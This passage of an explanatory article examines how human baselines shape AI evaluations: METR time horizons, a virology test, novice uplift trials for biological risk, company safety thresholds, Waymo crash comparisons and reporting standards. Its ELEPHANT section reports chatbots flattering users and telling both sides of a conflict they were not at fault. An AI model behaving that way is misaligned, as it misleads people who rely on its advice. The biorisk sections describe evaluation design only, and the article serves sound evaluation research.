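| Count no task as longer than 8 hours (METR, recent models) | 10–15% shorter | 0.5–0.8 behind |
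| Correct for noise in task lengths (METR, Claude Opus 4.6) | 25–40% shorter | 1.5–2.7 behind |

The noise correction is the least certain because it adds noise to the data and then extrapolates back to the result without noise. METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This supports the view of Kwa and colleagues at METR, who were also more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data to check. If METR did, the measured times for harder tasks would be too short relative to those for easier ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than the graph shows.

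Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spend reading instructions might explain part of this, since it lengthens short tasks without making them harder.

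A change that makes a task take people longer can sometimes make it easier for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of files, scrambled the file names and reworded the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question named a report by an abbreviation that didn't match the file, and o1 often searched for that exact term, found nothing and guessed.

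### What readers take from the graph

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph online as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. In January, METR (2026) published a reply from one of the original paper's main authors, who stands by the core results but thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR says on its own page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its first reason is that the people it times to set the baseline know much less about the work than an employee does. It adds that the tasks come from a few technical fields and that most jobs are less clearly defined than these tasks.

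In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks. The baseline could account for part of the gap if the companies measure tasks by how long their own staff would take, because staff have context that METR's contractors lack. But even an 18-fold difference in working time would leave some of the gap unexplained.

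### Why long tasks are hard to time

METR has measured human times for very few of its longest tasks. In the January set, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The earlier set had 14 such tasks, six with measured times. The newest models' horizons therefore depend most on the tasks with the least human data. METR (2026) acknowledged the shortage of long tasks in its February progress report, noting that the tasks used to calculate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

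Cost is one obstacle. Suppose METR wanted to time three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 27 hours. The successes alone would take 2,430 hours. If half of all attempts failed, and people gave up halfway through on average, the failures would add 1,215 hours. The total of 3,645 hours would exceed the 2,529 hours of human work behind the original study. This work would cost more than half a million dollars at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assume for an expert.

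People would still drop out even with a larger budget. Over several days, they have more chances to get stuck, lose interest or take other work, so those who finish are a less typical group. Paying people more to persist might help, but it could also keep them working on tasks they have no realistic chance of finishing. The paid experts in TasteVal did work for several days, but each attempt was expensive.

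Context also matters more in long projects. A self-contained ten-minute task can resemble a real step in someone's job, but a month of work usually depends on earlier decisions, colleagues and knowledge of the organisation. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees often need weeks before they contribute much. A contractor's time on such a project would include much of this learning, which an established employee would already have done.

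Graders need context too. Automatic tests can score a well-defined program, but a person often has to judge the result of a long, realistic task. When METR had people score solutions to its repository issues, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for the contractors'. Baselines for long, realistic projects may therefore require insiders to both do and grade the work, and few organisations can spare them for weeks at a time.

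## Baselines in safety evaluations: help for novices, and accidents

A claim that an AI system is dangerous needs a human baseline that fits the way the harm would happen. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers should compare what that person can do with and without the model. To judge the risk that a driverless car will hit someone, they should compare its crashes with those of the drivers it replaces.

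Developers often report instead how the model's score on a test compares with that of specialists. A model can outscore specialists without letting novices do what they otherwise could not, and vice versa. For example, it might outscore every virologist but be little use to a novice who can't carry out its advice.

### The specialists' score on a virology test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own work, other specialists reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

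To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas where they claimed expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

The format partly explains why specialists scored so low in their own fields. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes all the correct statements and no others. Suppose every question had seven statements and a specialist judged each one correctly 81% of the time, independently. The specialist would get 0.81^7, or 23%, of the questions right. Someone who judged 91% of the statements correctly would get 52%, so a gap of ten percentage points on individual statements would become a gap of 29 points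 on the test.

SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The most recent result below comes from SecureBio's April 2026 tests of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Score | Specialists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
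| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | All |

The last column compares the model with each specialist on that specialist's own questions, so the model gets no advantage from specialists answering outside their field.

The meaning of a right answer is less clear. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual specialists are worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it. A model trained on a whole field's writings somewhat resembles a pooled judgement. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is hard to tell which is right when specialists' agreement is the only standard.

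The format can also distort the comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that OpenAI had tested o3 on an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. The model scored 59% on that version and 44% on the harder one. Comparing the 59% with the specialists' 22% would give o3 a lead of 37 points instead of 22. The easier version also hid progress, because the older model o1 scored 59% on it too, but only 35% on the harder one.

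Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the human scores. Reed and colleagues added them to the company's chart, but acknowledge that they had to put a human score from the harder version of the virology test next to a model score from the easier version.

### What a score below the specialists rules out

Reed and colleagues describe performance below human experts as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Companies could use this argument while their models still scored below experts. According to Epoch AI, models were mostly below the expert baselines on public biological-risk tests in early 2023 but now clearly exceed them on most. One of the researchers behind a laboratory trial of novices concludes, in a post published by METR (2026), that such tests are no longer enough to assess the risk.

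The argument had a weakness even when models scored below specialists. Such a score is evidence that a model cannot replace a specialist adviser, but it does not rule out substantial help for people who have no adviser. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with internet access but no language models scored 5.1% on the virology test. If a model had scored 15%, well below the specialists, a novice who copied its answers would have nearly tripled their own score.

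Zhang and colleagues measured that help directly. For the question-and-answer tests, they recruited ten people without a science background, who alternated between working with and without models. With models, their score on the virology test rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the specialists' 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the specialists' 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, however, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the specialists' 32.5%.

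These results show that novices with a model can match unaided specialists on some written tests. The specialists had no models, so the results do not show that a model removes the advantage of expertise. Ten people are also too few to represent novices in general. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they may have had little reason to persist with a difficult web search.

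The paper says that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate across all eight sets of tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. So even on a written test, a model's score can be a poor predictor of how well its users do.

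### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus, using materials chosen to be safe.

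The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that could use the internet but not language models, and 77 to a group that could use both. The control group could search the web, read textbooks, research papers and forums, and watch videos, but could not ask anyone for help. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

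The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people in the control group did so, as did four in the group with models. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.76).

| Core task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Among all 153 participants, no single task showed a significant difference, though growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without, which was a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

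Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of participants reached the step in the group with models than in the group without them. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

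The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given them a 90% chance of finding a difference, but far fewer people succeeded. The control group's success rate was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success would raise that rate to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence against the large effect the researchers had expected, but weak evidence that models did not help at all.

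### The human baseline surprised the experts

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
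| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were wrong about the human baseline as well as the models. They expected more than four times as many unaided novices to succeed as did. Someone who thinks 30% of novices can already do the work has less reason to worry about what a model adds, but more reason to worry about novices in general. METR's post lists settling this disagreement as one of the trial's main benefits, because it will make a later trial's result, such as a rise of 15 percentage points, easier to interpret.

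The forecasters also estimated how much laboratory success matters for actual harm. They initially put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%, then lowered it to 0.2% in a second survey, after learning the trial's results. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 5% of novices succeeded with the internet and 25% with models, the estimate rose to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to raise the risk less than fivefold, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

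### How both findings can hold

Models can outscore virologists while novices with models do no better in a laboratory than novices without them, because the two studies test different steps in causing harm. The virology test supplies a specialist's description of the problem and ends when the model answers. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

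In the trial, models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got details wrong when participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA. People with models asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Only 16% of them completed this task, so at most 16% could have completed all three, however much models helped with the other two.

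Participants may also have used the models poorly. Over two-thirds of the questions on the virology test include an image, but 40% of participants with models never uploaded one. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment better than text can.

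The conditions differed from those a real attacker would face in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier. But they could not ask another person for help, study outside the sessions or spend months learning to use the models.

The trial cannot show what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR's post, and GPT-5.5 has since scored higher than o3 on the virology test. The trial's author suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what results on the quicker tests mean.

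### The same model, with an uplift of 20 points or 5

The estimated uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task unaided, 20% with a web search and 25% with the model. The estimated uplift is then 20 percentage points if the control group works unaided, but only 5 if it can search the web.

| Control group | Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift |
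|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 5% | 25% | 20 points, or 5 times |
| Web search | 20% | 25% | 5 points, or 1.25 times |

Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much the model helps someone who has nothing else, while the second measures what it adds for someone who can already search the web, as nearly everyone can. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, defines uplift in the second sense, relative to existing tools such as internet search.

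The choice of baseline also affects how large a trial has to be. Suppose 25% of people succeed at a task with an AI model's help. If 5% succeed with no help, researchers need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 20% succeed with web search, they need about 1,100 in each group. A small trial with a web-search control may therefore miss a real effect that a trial of the same size would easily detect against people with no help.

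In Zhang and colleagues' study, the uplift disappeared on one set of tasks for which both groups of novices received the key research paper. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to find it, a task a model could have helped with. Their evidence is weaker because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, a well-chosen document may sometimes help a novice as much as a language model does.

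A control group could also use older models, since many of these are already available. This suits a company that wants to know what its next release would add, but it can hide a gradual increase. Suppose that 20% succeed with a web search and that five successive models raise the rate to 24%, 28%, 32%, 36% and 40%. Each adds only four points, so none would cross a threshold of ten points. Together they double the success rate, which a control group without any language models would reveal.

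### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline for its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. The threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Nobody can now test people with the internet of 2021, but a control group with web access and no language models is close to that baseline.

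The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. The implied baseline is the same people without the model, though the wording leaves unclear what else they may use. Hong and colleagues' participants fit this description fairly well, since most were undergraduates in scientific fields. Zhang and colleagues' ten test-takers, from fields such as English and philosophy, had less technical background than the people described in either company's threshold.

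Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and considers whether the model's help would add to the expected harm. A success rate isn't enough to determine this, because expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each successful attempt causes.

Some thresholds use a baseline other than novices. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", includes enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, so a trial of novices cannot show whether a model has reached it. METR's post warns that trials with teams of experts will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. For AI research, the threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". That threshold is about replacing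 a worker, so the baseline is an employee doing a normal job.

None of these definitions gives a threshold, in percentage points, for "meaningful" or "significant" uplift. In the invented example, a company could describe the same model as giving novices five times their unaided chance of success or as raising their chance by five percentage points over web search. Naming the control group in advance would prevent the company from choosing the more convenient description afterwards.

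### Building a benchmark from human crashes

For driverless cars, the baseline is the human drivers the system would replace. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, compared its crash record with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in similar places. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

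To calculate the human crash rate, researchers have to take crashes from police records, divide them by an estimate of the distance people drove, and then make the result comparable with the automated system's rate. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* (2024), by Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, describes how they did this.

The human crash rate used to judge a self-driving taxi has to come from the same kinds of roads the taxi drives on. Cars crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a human average that includes many freeway miles would make people look safer than they are on the streets where the taxi drives. Even within a city, a taxi that spends most of its time downtown encounters more hazards per mile than the average car.

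The human and company crash rates must also use the same unit. Suppose human drivers cover 100 million miles and have 100 crashes, each between two cars. Their rate is one crash, or two crashed cars, per million miles. A company that counts every crash involving one of its cars should use the second figure, because the first would halve the human rate and make the company's cars look twice as bad relative to human drivers.

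Severity matters because driverless-car companies have to report many minor collisions that human drivers would settle between themselves or ignore. Comparing all crashes would therefore favour human drivers. Injury crashes are a better measure, although the US road safety agency NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of them are not reported to police, compared with about 60% of crashes that only damage property.

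Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate and so increases Waymo's lead. If the human rate behind the 82% figure assumes that 32% of crashes go unreported, Waymo's rate is 18% of the corrected rate, and police records cover only 68% of the human crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would be 1 − 0.18/0.68, or 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it accounts for eight percentage points of the reduction.

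Insurance claims offer a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The reduction was still 90% when compared with people driving the newest cars, which have more safety features, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. However, Waymo was involved in this study as well.

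### The average driver and the careful one

The average human crash rate includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers have half the average rate. Over a distance in which average drivers have 100 injury crashes, careful drivers would have 50 and Waymo's cars 18. Waymo's cars would then have 64% fewer injury crashes than careful drivers (1 − 18/50).

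| Human driver's crash rate | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|
| Average | 82% |
| Half the average | 64% |
| A quarter of the average | 28% |
| 18% of the average | None |

Waymo's record is the same in every row. It would still be better than that of a driver who crashes only a quarter as often as average, so the conclusion that its cars have fewer injury crashes holds against a much stricter baseline. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes would be prevented if Waymo's cars replaced a random mix of drivers. A careful, sober person deciding whether to take a Waymo taxi or drive needs the comparison in one of the lower rows.

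In 2022 Waymo's researchers also compared its system with a model they built of an attentive driver, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the hazard. They simulated how this driver would respond in reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona. The attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo's system therefore crashed in one third fewer cases than the attentive driver (25% versus 37.5%).

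That is a much smaller advantage than 82%, but the figures measure different things. The simulation used a small set of crashes in which another driver had created the danger, and it tested only how well the system responded. An attentive driver also avoids getting into many dangerous situations, and a driverless car might too. The simulated driver was a computer model that Waymo designed, so the result depends on how quickly the researchers assumed an attentive driver would react.

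Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, and the legal scholar William Widen object to relying on averages at all. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human one. A person who runs a red light and injures someone can't escape blame by pointing to years of safe driving, and they think a company shouldn't be able to either. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly sets its standard at "careful and competent human drivers".

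Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no harm. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Driving past a stopped school bus doesn't affect the number of injury crashes if no child is crossing, but a careful driver would not do it.

Koopman has also long warned that companies lack the mileage to make claims about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about three, on average, over 270 million miles. One or two more or fewer deaths would greatly change the comparison. The 82% figure covers injury crashes, which are far more common, and does not show that Waymo's cars reduce deaths by the same proportion.

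### When human behaviour is the norm

Some evaluations use people to define how a system ought to behave. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this to measure flattery by chatbots. It compared 11 language models' responses to requests for personal advice with answers written by people. It counted how often an answer protected the user's self-image, for example by offering reassurance, avoiding direct criticism or accepting a doubtful assumption in the question. The models did so 45 percentage points more often than people.

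Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases where the forum had decided they were. These verdicts are clear, but they come from an unusual group of anonymous strangers who enjoy judging disputes and have no friendship to protect. If the researchers had asked the users' friends instead, the human answers would probably have been more flattering and the gap smaller, even with the same chatbots.

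Typical human behaviour may also be the wrong target. A chatbot that matched the forum exactly would no longer count as flattering, but it might be needlessly harsh to someone in distress. One that matched people's friends might, like them, avoid saying anything unwelcome.

Another of the study's tests depends less on the choice of human baseline. The researchers described the same conflict from each side and asked the models who was at fault. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. This is a problem regardless of how often humans do the same, because the models' verdict changed with the person asking.

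A person who does the job carefully may be a good standard for advice, as for driving. A company that wants its chatbot to give honest advice would do better to compare the chatbot with counsellors and mediators than with forum users. These professionals would still disagree about how much comfort an honest answer should include, so the company would have to decide whom to follow.

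## How to design and report a human baseline

Researchers should first write down the claim they want the baseline to support. "The model is better than people at tax law" is too vague, because almost any group of people, tested in almost any way, could serve as evidence. A more useful claim is that the model answers questions from real tax returns correctly more often than the median qualified accountant who has 20 minutes and a reference library. This claim specifies who takes part, which questions they answer, how long they have, what they can consult and which human score counts. It also makes clear that the result would not apply to accountants who can ask a colleague.

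In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also asks evaluators to decide why they are testing a model before they choose a test. It asks them to define what they want to measure and to acknowledge what the definition leaves out. The order matters because a team that has already seen the scores can often find some group of people whom the model beats.

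### Choosing the people

After choosing a group that fits their claim, researchers still have to find people who belong to it. A 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recommends screening participants so that they all meet the same standard of education or expertise. If this is too difficult, researchers can divide a mixed group by background or performance. The study also advises recording each person's education and experience so that others can adjust the baseline later.

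Members of the research team should not be participants in the human baseline, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives this advice and shows how little evidence can support a human score. One claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator.

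A baseline should also include the spread of human scores. Suppose people average 50% on two tests. Everyone scores exactly 50% on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A model that scores 37.5% on both tests gets three quarters of the human average on each, but it does worse than everyone on the first and better than more than a third of people on the second.

### Matching the conditions or varying them on purpose

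Researchers should test people under the model's conditions if the claim is about ability, and under people's usual conditions if it is about current practice. If nobody knows whether a condition matters, it is best to randomly assign people to versions of the test that differ in that condition, as Lin and colleagues did with feedback. Testing every combination of two settings each for information, practice, time and tools would require 16 versions, so most studies can vary only the one or two conditions most likely to change the conclusion.

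Cowley and colleagues propose a framework with three principles: allow for the differences between human and machine cognition, match the test items and their difficulty, and follow good practice from experimental psychology. They demonstrate the framework on a test of learning from a single example. Participants saw five examples of each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth kind, then sorted new objects into the six kinds.

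The researchers used computer-generated nonsense objects, because people already know what real objects look like. They labelled each kind of object with a letter so that the names would not give participants clues. Because people forget pictures that a program can store perfectly, participants saw blurred reminders while they answered. About 10% of the trials checked whether participants were paying attention. After removing poor-quality data, the researchers had results from 134 people on 200 trials.

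| Objects | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, kind seen five times | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Easy, kind seen once | 54.4% | 95.8% |
| Hard, kind seen five times | 79.6% | 71.9% |
| Hard, kind seen once | 36.7% | 70.4% |

On the hard objects, the algorithm did better than people with the familiar kinds but far worse than people with the new kind. If one hard object in six belonged to the new kind, the algorithm would average 72.5% and people 71.7%. If half did, the algorithm would average 58% and people 71%. Whether the algorithm or people have the higher overall score therefore depends on the mix of objects.

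Cowley and colleagues accept that the matching was imperfect. Some participants may have compared each new object directly with the blurred reminders, despite instructions not to. A small pilot can catch some such problems before the main study. It can also show whether people understand the instructions, whether the pay is fair and how much scores vary.

### The cases and the scores

The cases should contain the outcome about as often as it occurs where the model will be used, because accuracy and the number of false alarms both depend on the base rate. When the outcome is rare, a balanced sample needs fewer cases to include enough positives. Researchers who use a balanced sample can recalculate accuracy for the real base rate from the hit rate and false-alarm rate, but people might have answered differently if they had seen the outcome at its real frequency.

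Two more baselines take little effort to add and make the scores easier to interpret. A trivial rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome, shows how much accuracy comes from the base rate alone. A simple model, like the two-fact formula in the recidivism studies, shows whether people or the AI system are more accurate than a prediction based on a few obvious facts.

Researchers should ask participants for probabilities wherever the task allows it, because they can convert probabilities to yes/no answers later but not the reverse. They should report accuracy along with a ranking score, such as AUC, and a probability score, such as the Brier score. If the real task ends in a decision, they should also ask for the decision, since many people don't use 50% as their dividing line.

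### Fixing the human score in advance

Suppose five specialists score 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and a model scores 65%. The model beats their median (60%) and their mean (63%) but falls well below the best specialist (90%). Researchers should name the main statistic before seeing the results, because otherwise they can report whichever comparison they prefer. They should also publish the other statistics beside it.

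The study for the Joint Research Centre prefers the median to the mean because a few extreme scores can distort the mean. The median suits a claim about the typical person, but an employer who wants to know how many errors a whole department makes needs the mean, because the worst performers' errors add to the total.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice to work out what a report should contain. Its framework places pilots and baselines in the stage before the main test. This order is useful because researchers who find a confusing question in the pilot can still change it for both people and models.

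A broad claim needs more than one baseline. To support a claim that a model has "expert-level knowledge of biology", researchers could test specialists in their own field, specialists in their own field with their usual software, and biologists from other fields. If the model beats all three groups, the choice of baseline matters little. If it beats only the biologists from other fields, researchers should name that group in the claim.

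### How many people and how many questions

A human average is uncertain because researchers have tested only some people on only some questions. If everyone answers the same questions, then roughly

variance of the human mean = σ_p²/P + σ_q²/Q,

where P is the number of people and Q the number of questions. The standard deviation of people's scores is σ_p, and σ_q is the standard deviation of the questions' difficulty, measured as the share of people who get each one right.

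Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. With five people, the standard error from sampling people is 8/√5 = 3.6 points. The 95% interval is about ±10 points, which is 2.8 standard errors rather than the usual 2, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With 30 people, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval is about ±3 points.

These intervals leave out the second term. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 25 points, using 50 questions adds a standard error of 25/√50 = 3.5 points. The next table combines both sources of error and, for simplicity, keeps the spread between people at 8 points.

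| People | Questions | Error from people | Error from questions | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 50 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Increasing the number of questions from 50 to 200 reduces the error by about 40% and requires four times as many answers, while increasing the number of people from 30 to 300 requires ten times as many answers and barely reduces the error.

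Whether to include the second term in the calculation depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only a claim about the wider population has to account for the choice of questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. The same can happen when comparing a model with people.

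If people and the model answer the same questions, some of this error cancels out, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. How much cancels depends on whether the same questions are hard for both. Suppose difficulty has a standard deviation of 25 points for each. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.8 between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model, the questions add a standard error of 2.2 points to the gap between the two scores. With no correlation, they add 5 points, more than they add to the human score alone. NIST's analysis of GPQA found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models, so researchers shouldn't assume that most of the error cancels.

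Individual scores are much less certain than averages. On 50 yes/no questions, the score of someone whose true accuracy is 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/50), or about 7 points, from chance alone. Suppose each person answers a different random set of 50 questions and the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The variance of the scores is then 64 (8²), of which chance accounts for about 47. That leaves 17, so people's true abilities have a standard deviation of only about 4 points. Most of the difference in score between the best and worst participants would be luck. A claim about the best person therefore needs far more questions per person than a claim about the average, or a second test of the top scorers.

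The number of people a study needs also depends on the size of the gap. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the questions add no error, a study needs a little over 20 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between a model's known score and the human mean, and about 125 to detect a 2-point gap. If a model leads by 30 points, five people are enough to show that it is ahead.

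### What STREAM asks companies to report

A reader can check these choices only if the report describes them. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit. The criteria on baselines are as follows.

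| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, and differences from the AI system's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated participants, and how long they typically spent on a question |
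| No human baseline | A brief reason | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why it is a useful comparison, and its main uncertainties |

The model report should include the information about the human participants even if another organisation tested them and published the details elsewhere. Otherwise, readers may have to trace a score back through several documents to find out who the "experts" were.

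McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants with too little time or motivation will set an artificially low baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Conversely, a company that wants to show that its model is below expert level could recruit exceptionally good experts, which would make the model look safer. Describing the participants' qualifications and recruitment helps readers notice either problem.

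The standard includes invented examples of good reporting. In one, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between experts, more than twice the 8 points assumed above. With that much variation, narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 150 experts. The example shows why researchers should estimate the spread in a pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.

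STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could get full credit for a baseline of three unmotivated students as long as it described them properly, but readers would then be able to see that the comparison was weak.

### What three model reports contained

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. By the same count, the Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

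Between them, the reports partly or fully met 16 of 23 criteria, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores for the virology test, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology result is less reliable because the formats were mismatched.

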